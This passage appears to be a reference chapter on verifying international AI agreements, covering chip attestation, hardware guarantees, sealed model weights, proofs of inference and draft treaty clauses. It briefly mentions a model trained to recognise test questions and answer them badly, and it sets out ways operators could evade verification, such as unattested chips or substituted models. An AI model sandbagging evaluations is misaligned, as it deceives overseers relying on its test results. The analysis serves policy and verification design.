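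Confidential computing also lets two parties combine secrets. A developer could put its model into a protected area and a verifier could add its test questions, and only a pass or fail result would come out. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology organisation. Scher and Thiergart note that the verifier would also have to check that the tested model had the same code and weights as the one the developer had trained or released.

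Under START I, the testing state calculated a missile's acceleration profile, and the other side checked it against tapes and intercepted signals. With attestation, approved software on a chip would do the calculation, and the inspector might never see the underlying data. This protects the developer's secrets much better but leaves the inspector with less to check.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

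*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious version of this idea, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The design places each AI chip, or group of chips, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes in either direction. If anyone interferes with the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including its signing key.

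Guarantee processors could also combine their records. In a training run on 10,000 chips, each processor would count the operations on its own chip, and together they would sign a single claim that the model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, without disclosing the exact figure. Their messages to each other would be authenticated, so the developer could not secretly leave some of the run's chips out of the total.

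States could also let the processors enforce rules. A processor might halt a training run above an agreed size, or block its chip unless the owner installed a software update every three months. Enforcement could prevent a violation instead of only revealing it, but whoever controlled the updates would have great power over another country's computing. START I, by contrast, gave neither side a way to stop the other's missile tests. Petrie and colleagues propose reducing the danger by requiring several states to approve each rule.

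The full design could take several years to develop. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers changes to existing chips, including retrofitted hardware and a network card that would serve as the guarantee processor. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that engineers could probably design and test one retrofittable version in less than two years. Early versions might have to rely on locks, seals and cameras, which would make them more practical but leave more work for inspectors.

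### Five hundred chips outside the system

Attestation covers only the chips that provide it. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, of which 9,500 send genuine attestations showing that they run approved software. The other 500, or 5%, send nothing, and the operator uses them for a secret training run. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second for 90 days, the total is

500 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

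After 58 days, the secret run would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP cap proposed by Scher and colleagues, and it would finish more than 50% above that limit.

| Unattested chips | Share of the site | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3.1 × 10²³ | 289 days |
| 322 | 3.2% | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 90 days |
| 500 | 5% | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 58 days |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 29 days |

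The assumed speed is reasonable for older chips such as the H100, but newer chips are faster. Asad and Grunseid measured about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second on each B200 during training without protection. At that speed, 500 chips would reach the cap in 37 days.

How much coverage an agreement needs depends on its cap. Some proposals set their bans as high as 10²⁷ FLOP. The operator would need nearly eight years to reach that total using all 10,000 chips at the original speed, so 500 missing chips would hardly matter. But 95% coverage, which would miss those 500 chips, is not enough under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

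Inspectors could find the 500 chips fairly easily if they were allowed into the building and could pick chips by hand. Each randomly chosen chip would have a 5% chance of being unattested, so checking 59 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors would have to return at unpredictable times, because the owner of an Nvidia chip can turn confidential mode on and off. If the chips were in another, undeclared building, inspectors would need a chip register like the one Shavit proposed.

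### Other things an attestation leaves open

A chip's attestation doesn't show how much computation the chip did. The check usually takes place at startup, so its result is the same whether the chip then works for an hour or three months. To enforce a FLOP cap, the approved software would have to keep a running total that survived restarts, and the verifier would have to combine the totals from all the chips in a run.

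A valid signature also does not show where the chip is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that found a common protocol could confirm a server's software but not its location. An inspector who wants to match attestations to the chips in a particular building therefore needs a physical check as well.

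The measurement may also leave out parts of the system. On the B300 servers that Yin and Wang tested, customers could check the CPU and the AI chips but not the software controlling the switches between the chips. The operator still controlled that software. Larger systems have more parts to check, and an Nvidia talk at the CC Summit (2026) called it a challenge to attest dozens of AI chips, CPUs and switches as a single system.

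The signature is only as reliable as the hardware that protects the key. Researchers with physical access have defeated some of these protections, and Intel and AMD have replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks. That limit is defensible for a commercial product, since a cloud company would risk its business by attacking its customers. But it is a serious problem for an arms control agreement, because the inspected state may control the building and the chips for years and have a strong reason to tamper with them.

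Hardware flaws are also expensive to fix. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They conclude that current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be secure enough for this kind of verification. Seals, cameras and inspections could make up for some of the weakness, but an agreement that relied on them would be less convenient than one based on remote attestation alone.

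### Why a state may distrust a foreign maker's keys

A state could check the signatures itself with the public keys instead of using Nvidia's checking service. But it would still depend on private keys that Nvidia created. If Nvidia had kept copies, or the US government had obtained some, whoever held them could sign false attestations that passed every check. A foreign government could not easily rule this out.

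Suppose China is inspecting an American data centre full of Nvidia chips. The evidence would come from hardware made by a company under American law, and Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether the US government had influenced that company. If American inspectors were checking Nvidia chips in China, they might trust the signatures more, but the Chinese operator would worry that the chips contained a backdoor or a way to shut them down. If Huawei had made the chips in China, the American inspectors would have to rely on a Chinese company's keys.

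A single attestation can also depend on hardware from more than one company. Nvidia's check requires evidence from an Intel or AMD processor, and Google chose AMD processors over its own for its first confidential AI system, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. All four companies are American, so a government that distrusts the United States gains little from having more than one involved.

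Such suspicions have some history. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They think an international review of an existing chip, in which its designers justify each choice, could remove many concerns, but that a very suspicious state might insist on a new, jointly developed design.

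If the two sides could not work together even on that, each could supply its own guarantee processor. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden flaw in one processor would then not be enough to falsify a result. The part that compared the outputs would still need an enclosure both sides trusted. Aarne and Petrie suggest building this enclosure in layers, with each side making one layer.

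Both sides would also have to monitor the factories, since a factory could tamper with a chip even if its design was sound. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely testing a random sample of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a factory had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, assuming the tests always recognised a compromised device. For 500 devices, the number in the earlier example, the chance falls to 39%. Testing six devices in every thousand would raise it to 95%.

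START I offers only a partial precedent for relying on foreign equipment. Each government accepted playback machines from the other, but the machines only read tapes, and each side could check the tapes against its own intercepts. A state that accepts attestation from a foreign chip would want a similar independent check.

### Checking a data centre without trusting its chips

One such check would use monitoring equipment on network links. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes hashing traffic at a gateway between the data centre and the outside world. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and could later require the operator to produce the data behind some of them in a secure facility.

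The operator would also need to know that the equipment wasn't sending its secrets to the verifier. A passive splitter in the optical fibre would give the operator a copy of everything going to the verifier, so the operator could recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else was being sent. The gateway would standardise the timing and technical labels of messages, which an operator might otherwise use to smuggle out results. The two sides wouldn't have to trust any one processor.

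This method can work with encrypted traffic. The gateway could sit where the operator has already decrypted incoming traffic. Otherwise, the gateway would hash the encrypted traffic and the operator would store the session keys so that the secure facility could decrypt selected records later. The agreement would have to require operators to keep those keys, and a workload whose keys never left the protected area of a chip would not comply.

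A gateway would make a model trained on the 500 chips harder to use, but it would not prevent the training. The operator would have to get the weights out without leaving a suspicious hash, or run the model inside the building and pass off its answers as the output of a declared one. Inspectors would still have to make sure nobody used an unmonitored cable or carried the weights out on a drive.

Power measurements could provide further evidence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks an operator's declarations against the electrical current its chips draw. Baker and colleagues consider external devices easier to secure than features inside an AI chip, because designers can build them for security alone and add them to existing hardware. But the devices are less precise because they are outside the chip and measure its activity indirectly. Close monitoring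 might also require one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues provides for continuous on-site verification and lets the agreement's technical body choose and update the methods, which may include re-running declared workloads. If that body decides that the available methods can't provide enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors or another approved method must confirm that they stay off.

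## Sealed model weights

Whoever holds a model's weights can run it for years after training ends, on any suitable computer. Inspectors who watched every chip during training may therefore still need to check what the developer does with the weights. Developers usually seal them, which means storing them encrypted so that only specified keys or hardware can open them. Inspectors who can't open a sealed 200-gigabyte file can't tell whether it contains a permitted model, a banned one or company records unrelated to AI.

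### Why developers seal their weights

In a report on protecting weights from theft, RAND (2024) explained why thieves would want them more than anything else a developer owns. Weights combine the results of the training data, the research and the computing. The computing reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids all of these costs and can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND estimated that running such a model then cost less than half a cent per thousand word fragments.

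Most people who use a model never need to read its weights, because they send questions and receive answers through an interface. OpenAI said it offered outsiders its most capable models only through an interface because of the control this provides, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND report identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security against them. SecurityWeek reports that RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that some of the necessary measures might take five years. One of those measures was hardware that could decrypt weights and run the model without releasing the decrypted weights.

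Developers now have early schemes for sealing model weights. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published what they called a sketch of a scheme that releases the decryption key only after attestation, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a similar standard from the company OPAQUE for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own computers. An OPAQUE executive said the standard "protects the model from the customer".

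Frontier AI developers also committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) by Apollo Research, which tests AI models. Apollo warned that the commitment may have little effect if evaluators' access or resources are too limited. An evaluator can have this kind of access without a copy of the weights, and so can a verifier, who might need to confirm which model a company is running, test the model's abilities or re-run part of its training.

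### Confirming which model is in use

The least intrusive check compares hashes (digital fingerprints) of the weights, which reveal nothing useful about the weights themselves. The developer gives the verifier a hash when it declares a model. Approved software on the machines that run the model later hashes the weights as they load, and the verifier checks that the two hashes match. At two gigabytes a second, hashing 200 gigabytes takes less than two minutes.

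Hashes are too sensitive for some purposes. Developers often round weights to fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run. This barely changes the model's answers but completely changes its hash. A developer would have to register every version it uses, and the verifier could confirm each conversion by repeating it on a jointly guarded machine. A little further training also changes the hash, but the new hash doesn't show whether the developer corrected a minor fault or added a banned ability.

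Someone also has to check the first fingerprint. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), a trusted registrar receives the weights, checks their structure and publishes an identifier for the model. This works for the public models the paper considers, but for sealed weights the registrar would have to be a guarded machine that kept no copy of them.

A verifier who doesn't trust the company's machines can check the model's answers instead. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compact fingerprint of the intermediate numbers a model computes while answering. The verifier runs the same text through the declared model and checks the result against the fingerprint. The verifier needs the weights to do this, so the comparison would also have to take place in a guarded machine.

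*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that a match confirms the text is consistent with the declared model's calculations, but not that the model generated it. A company could generate a reply with a banned model, then run the finished text through the declared one to obtain the right fingerprint. Statistical tests that compare many answers with the declared model's usual behaviour are even less intrusive, but they can't confirm that the model produced any particular answer.

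### Proving that a model produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof can link an answer to committed weights without revealing them. These proofs have become much faster. In November 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* put the proving time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per word fragment for models the size of Llama 2. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles about 110 fragments a second on a single H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, says FlashProve could be used to enforce a rule that companies may run only approved models.

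*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the developer first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. Each proof covers up to 1,024 fragments, is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Proving an answer uses 72 to 94 times as much chip time as producing it, so proving every answer would be impractical, but a company could prove a random sample of 300 in about 47 minutes on one H100.

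The formula for sampling training segments gives 300 checks a 95% chance of catching a company that uses another model for 1% of its answers. That assumes every substituted answer fails the check, which FlashProve doesn't guarantee. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that a FlashProve proof checks only one fragment by default, the one the model rates most likely to come next. If the substitute model would choose the same fragment 80% of the time, the chance of detection falls to 45%.

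Honest companies would also fail some checks. FlashProve uses whole-number arithmetic, and Solberg reports that its top choice differs from the ordinary 16-bit model's at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. A company running the declared model in the ordinary way would therefore have 20 to 28 mismatches in 300 single-fragment checks, and the substitutions would add fewer than one. A verifier would have to either require companies to run the whole-number version or use FlashProve's optional check, which covers every fragment of a reply but applies a looser standard.

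Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a whole reply, including the model's random choices and stopping point. Proving a reply takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing it and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 fragments. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. An inspector receiving 300 proofs a day would have that many in 67 days. Solberg recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public.

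*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the problem of whole-number arithmetic by proving answers from a company's normal software without disclosing the weights. The results so far are mainly for small models, and a proof for one with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes checks that require less computation. Some use sampling, and another has two competing servers run the same calculation. If their results differ, a referee repeatedly halves the range of steps to search until it finds the first step where the servers differ. For a million steps this takes about 20 rounds, and the referee has to repeat only one step. Two rival states could each supply a server, but both servers would need the weights and so would have to stay inside the guarded site.

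### Testing abilities without releasing the model

None of these methods shows what a model can do, so the verifier has to run the model on test questions to find out. The least intrusive way is to use a protected or jointly guarded machine that releases only the score. Existing protected chips may not withstand an attack by a determined state, so the safer choice for now would be an ordinary server with no outside connection, in a room that both sides guard.

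The developer might fear that the verifier's test would leak the weights through its score. The developer can limit this risk by fixing the format of the result. A score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values and carries less than seven bits of information, while the weights fill 1.6 trillion bits. Even a thousand malicious tests would release fewer than 7,000 bits. The machine should also publish the score at a fixed time, so that nobody can use a delay as a signal.

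Testing requires only a small machine. If the model with 100 billion weights answers 10,000 questions and writes 10,000 tokens for each, the job takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Eight chips, each performing 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, would finish in about seven hours. The guards and the joint inspection of the equipment would probably cost more than the computing. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed small clusters that both sides could secure among the things that still had to be built.

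A low score can also be misleading, because the developer might have trained the model to recognise test questions and answer them badly. The verifier could check for this by comparing its test answers with those customers receive, or by training the model a little further inside the machine to see whether hidden abilities emerge. A machine with no outside connection can't fully test a model that normally works by browsing the internet. Scher and Thiergart warned that the science of testing was at an early stage, so even tests on a perfectly secure machine might not show whether a model had a banned ability.

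### Re-running training, and keys that nobody holds alone

If a verifier doubts how a developer made a model, it can have the trusted cluster re-run a few segments of the training. The developer has to unseal some saved models for this. Models saved late in the run are nearly as valuable as the finished one, but if the verifier exempts them, the developer can cheat in that part of the run without being caught.

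Re-running also risks exposing the training code. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some technical ideas. Unlike weights, these ideas aren't stored in a single file that a developer can secure. Re-running is therefore the most intrusive of the three checks, and a verifier should use it to check the weights only when fingerprints and tests leave serious doubt.

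Some doubts arise years later, when the developer may have deleted the model. The parties could preserve it by keeping a sealed copy in escrow, under shared control. They can split the key so that no single party can open the copy, using the standard method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 42. The person splitting it picks a random number, say 15, and calculates three shares from the line

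f(x) = 42 + 15x

The shares are f(1) = 57, f(2) = 72 and f(3) = 87. Any two of them fix the line. The holders of 57 and 72 can see that it rises by 15 each step, so its value at zero is 57 − 15, or 42. One share alone fits a different line for every possible key. (Real systems use far larger numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that a share gives no clue to the key's size.)

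If the developer, the verifier and a neutral party each hold a share of the key and any two shares can open the sealed copy, the developer can't block an inspection by losing its share. But the verifier and the neutral party could also open the copy without the developer. Requiring all three shares prevents this but lets any party block an inspection. A reasonable compromise is to require two shares and keep the copy at the developer's site under both sides' locks. The holders should combine their shares only inside the guarded machine, because anyone who sees two shares can reconstruct the key.

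Storing a sealed copy costs little, since even several terabytes fit on a few drives. Keeping it secure for decades is harder. Unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems that protect information online (ABC News, *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses*, 2026). AI companies have told the NSA that they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power (Constantin, *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, 2026). A rival that held a sealed copy could wait for better methods of attack. Splitting the key doesn't help if someone can break the file's encryption, which is another reason the verifier shouldn't hold the file.

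### One inspection, from declaration to result

Suppose an agreement bans companies from offering any model that scores above 40 out of 100 on a secret test of its ability to plan cyberattacks. A developer declares a model with 100 billion weights, and the verifier decides to inspect it.

| Step | What happens | What the developer learns | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration | The developer hands over the model's size and a hash of each version in use | Nothing | The size and fingerprints |
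| 2. Sampling | The verifier collects answers as an ordinary customer, then asks for proof of 300 of them | Which customer was the verifier | Whether the answers fit the declared model |
| 3. Loading | The developer unseals the weights inside a guarded machine, which hashes them | That the machine runs only software it approved | Whether the hash matches the declaration |
| 4. Testing | The verifier loads encrypted questions, and the machine runs the test | The score | The score |
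| 5. Clearing | Staff erase the machine while both sides watch, and all its drives stay on site | That the inspectors took no copy | That the developer did not keep the questions |

The verifier has to collect the answers before identifying itself, because otherwise the company could use the declared model only for the verifier. Step 3 then links the tested model to the one customers use.

If the score is 31, the model passes without the verifier seeing any of its weights. If it is 43, the verifier can complain without explaining how it collects intelligence, whereas American officials could not complain about telemetry encryption without doing so. The developer may dispute the result. The two sides might then have to examine the questions together, and the verifier could not use those questions again. Refusing to load the weights would count against the developer, as would refusing to decrypt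 a training log.

### A warhead could be separated from its rocket

START I could let a state encrypt some data from a separated front section because open data from the rocket stages was enough to check throw-weight. Similarly, under an agreement that caps training FLOP, the verifier can check the total from the training log while the finished weights stay sealed except for a fingerprint. A limit on capability is different because the weights are both the secret and the thing the agreement limits. A developer can't show what the model can do by opening some weights and encrypting the rest, since an ability such as writing attack software isn't stored in a separate block of weights that a verifier could read.

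The two sides can still allow a model to be run without allowing its weights to be read. Running it reveals something, though, because a rival with enough answers could train an imitation, and RAND counts mimicry among the risks to weights. For this reason, the machine would release scores but not answers. This arrangement also requires more trust than START I did. A monitor could usually tell from outside which part of a missile was transmitting, while a verifier has to trust the guarded machine to have run the right model and reported the right score.

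Opponents of inspection can reasonably argue that any way into the weights is also a way to steal them. The inspectors might work for one of the few governments capable of defeating the best security, and a single theft could not be undone. This is a strong argument against giving a verifier a copy or a key. It is weaker against letting inspectors use a disconnected machine on the developer's premises, because the developer already decrypts the same weights every day on servers that answer queries over the internet. The disconnected machine would add some risk, but inspectors would use it for only a few hours, under supervision.

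Supporters of inspection reply that if nobody could check sealed weights, a state could hide a banned model behind a claim of ordinary security. They are right about models that a company declares under a false description, but inspection would not find a model that a state never declared. The verifier would have no fingerprint to compare and no file to open, and could not inspect every encrypted file in the country.

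One response is to check that chips run only permitted models. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) considers this technically easier than checking training, but warns against relying on it alone. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) judges that the technical tools are not ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres.

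The size of a finished model supports Lui's warning. The 100-billion-weight model fits in the memory of four H100s, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A state could not serve millions of people from such a cluster, but a small military or intelligence team could use a banned model there without inspectors checking the chips. The verifier would have had the best chance of finding that model during training, when it needed thousands of chips.

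## Drafting a clause and testing it

The most detailed draft treaty on AI reuses the SALT rule on concealment. Under Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party promises not to interfere with the others' national technical means or to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by those means. Their commentary traces the language to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. None of the fifteen articles mentions encryption, so the draft has no counterpart to the Second Common Understanding.

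### The concealment rule in AI treaty drafts

The old wording causes new problems when applied to a data centre. Scher and colleagues count signals interception and "cyber" capabilities as national technical means, so their rule, read literally, could prohibit encrypting a cable or keeping out a foreign government's hackers. A company would have a partial defence, because the rule protects only monitoring that complies with international law, but governments disagree about how much hacking the law permits. The draft also provides for security standards at monitored facilities, according to MIRI, so a company might have to install the same protection that the concealment rule seems to forbid.

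Scher and colleagues also left out the exemption for current practices, which the 1972 rule and SALT II both contained. In computing, that exemption would have covered most encryption.

Their draft relies much less on this rule than on a duty to show evidence. An operator that wants approval for a large training run must give inspectors supervised access to its code and data, and poor access is a ground for refusal. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. An inspector who refuses does not have to explain what encryption has hidden, which avoids the disclosure problem of the 1980s but also lets a rival block a run for no good reason.

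*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same wording on concealment but assigns verification to an international agency. A declared run can go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency may extend that period. The agency would keep information about declared runs confidential unless it found a violation, whereas the technical body in the agreement by Scher and colleagues passes everything it learns to the United States and China. A company would therefore probably surrender evidence more willingly to the agency than to the technical body.

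Neither draft specifies which records an operator must create during a run or how long it must keep them. Inspectors may ask for saved models, but an operator that had already deleted them could argue that it was not required to keep them.

The concealment rule also comes mostly from bilateral treaties. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) examined a database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, in treaties between two parties. Scher and colleagues cite similar language in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has many parties, so the database may classify that treaty differently or leave it out. Either way, there is little experience of applying such a rule among many states.

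### Four ways to write the rule

A conditional ban, as in SALT II, forbids encryption only when it impedes verification. This condition would be even vaguer for AI than it was for missiles. Foreign monitors can learn so little from outside a data centre that lawyers could argue either that encryption impedes nothing, because the monitors could not have read the data anyway, or that it impedes everything. Companies could keep encrypting while governments argued, so the harm to ordinary security would be small. But a government that complained would have to explain what it had lost. The wording would not go out of date, though its effect would change whenever a monitor gained or lost a way to collect information.

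START I's general ban with listed exceptions was much clearer than SALT II's rule, and nobody had to reveal a monitoring method to enforce it. Its exceptions covered at most eleven flight tests a year. An AI version would need exceptions for payments, patient records, model weights and most web traffic. A developer could use any of these to hide a training run, since an outsider can't tell one encrypted job from another. The drafters would also have to add an exception for each new security product.

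A voluntary exchange, as in New START, could be a sensible first step because it harms nobody's security and reveals little about monitoring. Scher and colleagues propose a staged plan in which the United States and China exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, without weights or algorithms, and announce large training runs in advance. The participants can easily update what they exchange, but each chooses what to show and can easily stop.

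The last option is to require a list of specified evidence and have no rule on encryption. A verifier can easily tell whether each item has arrived. The harm to security depends on how the verifier examines the evidence, and is small if the operator opens it only inside guarded equipment. The list reveals what the verifier wants to check, but not what the verifier can already find out by other means. Its main weakness is that it can become outdated. A list written in 2023, when pretraining mattered most, might have included little about reinforcement learning.

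| Design | Clarity | Harm to normal security | Disclosure of monitoring methods | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional ban | Poor | Small | High, for any government that complains | Wording lasts, but its effect shifts |
| General ban with exceptions | Good | Severe | Low | Poor, as new products need new exceptions |
| Voluntary exchange | Good, but with no right to data | None | Low | Easy to update and easy to abandon |
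| Duty to provide evidence | Good | Small, with guarded checks | Moderate | Poor unless someone updates the list |

The duty to provide evidence suits AI best, because it can be clear without weakening security and a technical body can keep the list current. But a state that hides an entire data centre declares no workloads there, so it owes no evidence about them. The 1972 wording still works reasonably well for that kind of concealment, such as disguising a building or its power lines. An agreement could keep that wording and add that encryption does not count as concealment.

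### An illustrative clause

The following text is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are only starting points. It assumes the thresholds of Scher and colleagues, with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training and monitoring from 10²². One chip-hour is an hour's use of one H100 or its equivalent. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, which is about 2,800 chip-hours. (The 18 days given earlier for the same chips assumed slower arithmetic, but a threshold has to allow for an efficient operator.)

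1. Operators may encrypt any data, whether in storage, in transit or in use. Encryption does not in itself breach this Agreement.

2. The Schedule lists the evidence that operators owe for each limit. They owe nothing that the Schedule does not list. For a workload of less than 2,800 chip-hours, they owe only a count of the hours.

3. Operators create the listed records as the work proceeds. They give the technical body a hash commitment to those records every day, and also after every 28,000 chip-hours. They keep the records, and the keys needed to read them, until the technical body releases them.

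4. Before a workload starts, the inspected Party and the technical body agree on a method of checking. Operators open the selected records inside the agreed equipment. They do not have to hand over keys, training logs or model weights.

5. The following are acts of denial: altering or destroying a record before its release; refusing to open a selected record; tampering with measuring equipment or attestations; dividing a workload to stay below a threshold; and leaving chips out of the count.

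6. A Party may exempt the content of a defence workload from checking if it gives 30 days' notice. It still counts the chip-hours. Its exempt workloads may use no more than 140,000 chip-hours a year in total.

7. Operators open selected records within five days of a request, and have 14 days to repair or replace defective evidence. A workload stops while any hash commitment is overdue.

8. The technical body reviews the Schedule every six months. Its changes take effect after 60 days unless a Party objects. Existing items stay in force until a change takes effect. The technical body may not create new limits.

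9. A Party breaches this clause if listed evidence is still missing or defective when the time for repair ends. The other Parties need not prove why it is missing or how this affected verification. A breach of this clause does not in itself prove that a Party exceeded a limit.

| Schedule: limit | Evidence owed |
|---|---|
| Cap on training FLOP | Chip-hours, number of weights, amount of data, saved models |
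| Approved techniques | Training code, and saved models for re-running selected segments |
| Ban on certain training data | The data in order of use, for scanning in the agreed equipment |
| Limit on a model's abilities | A hash of each version in use, and a test score from the agreed equipment |
| Workloads declared as something other than training | Chip-hours, and either an attestation or a measurement of chip current showing that the job is not training |

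### Where the paragraphs come from

The Second Common Understanding also began by leaving each side free to encrypt, but then limited that freedom without making clear how far. Paragraph 1 has no exception, so a company can improve its security without wondering whether a foreign agency will lose a source of intelligence.

In the 1980s, Soviet officials asked which telemetry channels the Americans needed and never got an answer. Paragraph 2 settles that question before anyone complains. It follows START I, which required a full explanation only of the data relevant to its limits. Most small users have almost nothing to do under the 2,800-hour threshold. Baker and colleagues likewise want verifiers to avoid intruding on small projects.

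SALT II did not clearly forbid a state from keeping its only recording on board the missile or from recording nothing. START I required both measurement and broadcast, and paragraph 3 does the same for computing records. Operators must also keep the keys, since an encrypted record is useless if nobody can open it. The technical body would normally release most saved models soon after drawing its random sample.

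START I could require states to hand over telemetry tapes because a tape doesn't give the recipient a working missile. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so paragraph 4 has the verifier's test run where the weights are kept instead of requiring a copy. Agreeing on the equipment beforehand also rules out late objections to it.

The SALT negotiators did name some forbidden acts. SALT II's Third Common Understanding on concealment bans shelters over missile silos, but only if they impede verification. START I dropped that condition for the acts it named. Paragraph 5 also omits the condition, but its list does not include encryption. The ban on dividing workloads resembles a rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues against breaking up groups of chips to avoid monitoring.

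Paragraph 6 borrows its structure from START I's exceptions. Sixteen H100s running all year use 140,000 chip-hours, so the exemption gives each state the equivalent of one more cluster of the size that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. That is half the compute needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

START I's deadlines would be far too long for AI workloads. A replacement tape could arrive 125 days after a missile test, but Scher and colleagues' figures imply that 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days. Their draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Five days is reasonable for an explanation only if the chips stop running in the meantime, and even a daily hash would be too infrequent at a site of that size. Paragraph 3 therefore also requires a hash after every 28,000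 chip-hours, a tenth of the amount needed to reach the cap. Under paragraph 7, the workload must stop if the hash is late.

The Americans' proposal to return to the practices of June 1979 was hard to apply to missiles that had not yet flown. AI will constantly create similar problems. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the 1997 protocols of the Chemical Weapons Convention largely still work. Paragraph 8 lets the technical body adjust the list, but either rival could block a change, so a state could prevent updates but could not shorten the list alone.

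The technical body would also need people who understand the newest methods. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

A party can complain under paragraph 9 without arguing about intent or the effect on verification, just as a party to START I could when a tape was missing. Scher and colleagues go further in one respect, by presuming that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Paragraph 9 includes no presumption about motive, because honest operators also lose files.

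### Seven situations

We can test the SALT II wording on AI by replacing "telemetric information" in the Second Common Understanding with "data about AI workloads". Each state could then encrypt this data unless it was deliberately denying information in a way that impeded verification.

| Situation | SALT II wording | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital runs a model in a protected area | Probably allowed, but hard to confirm | Allowed, with evidence that the job is not training |
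| A bank trains a small model | Allowed, if the verifier believes the bank | Allowed, with a count of chip-hours |
| A laboratory encrypts its logs but commits to them | Open to dispute | Allowed |
| A company encrypts a link after a theft | Open to dispute | Allowed, with the same evidence due as before |
| A large job runs without attestation | Probably no breach | Breach, unless the operator supplies other listed evidence |
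| A developer loses a key | No breach if accidental | Breach, unless the developer repairs the gap in time |
| Armed forces train a secret model | Open to dispute | Content exempt up to the annual allowance, then checked |

Suppose the hospital uses eight H100s all year to examine scans with a trained model. That is about 70,000 chip-hours, 25 times the threshold, so even this harmless user must provide more than a count. It could use approved software that only runs trained models, and supply the attestation. Otherwise, the data centre could attach a probe to the chips' power cables to measure current. Neither method reveals patient records. Classifiers based on chip current still make mistakes, so the technical body should take repeated readings before raising a concern with a hospital.

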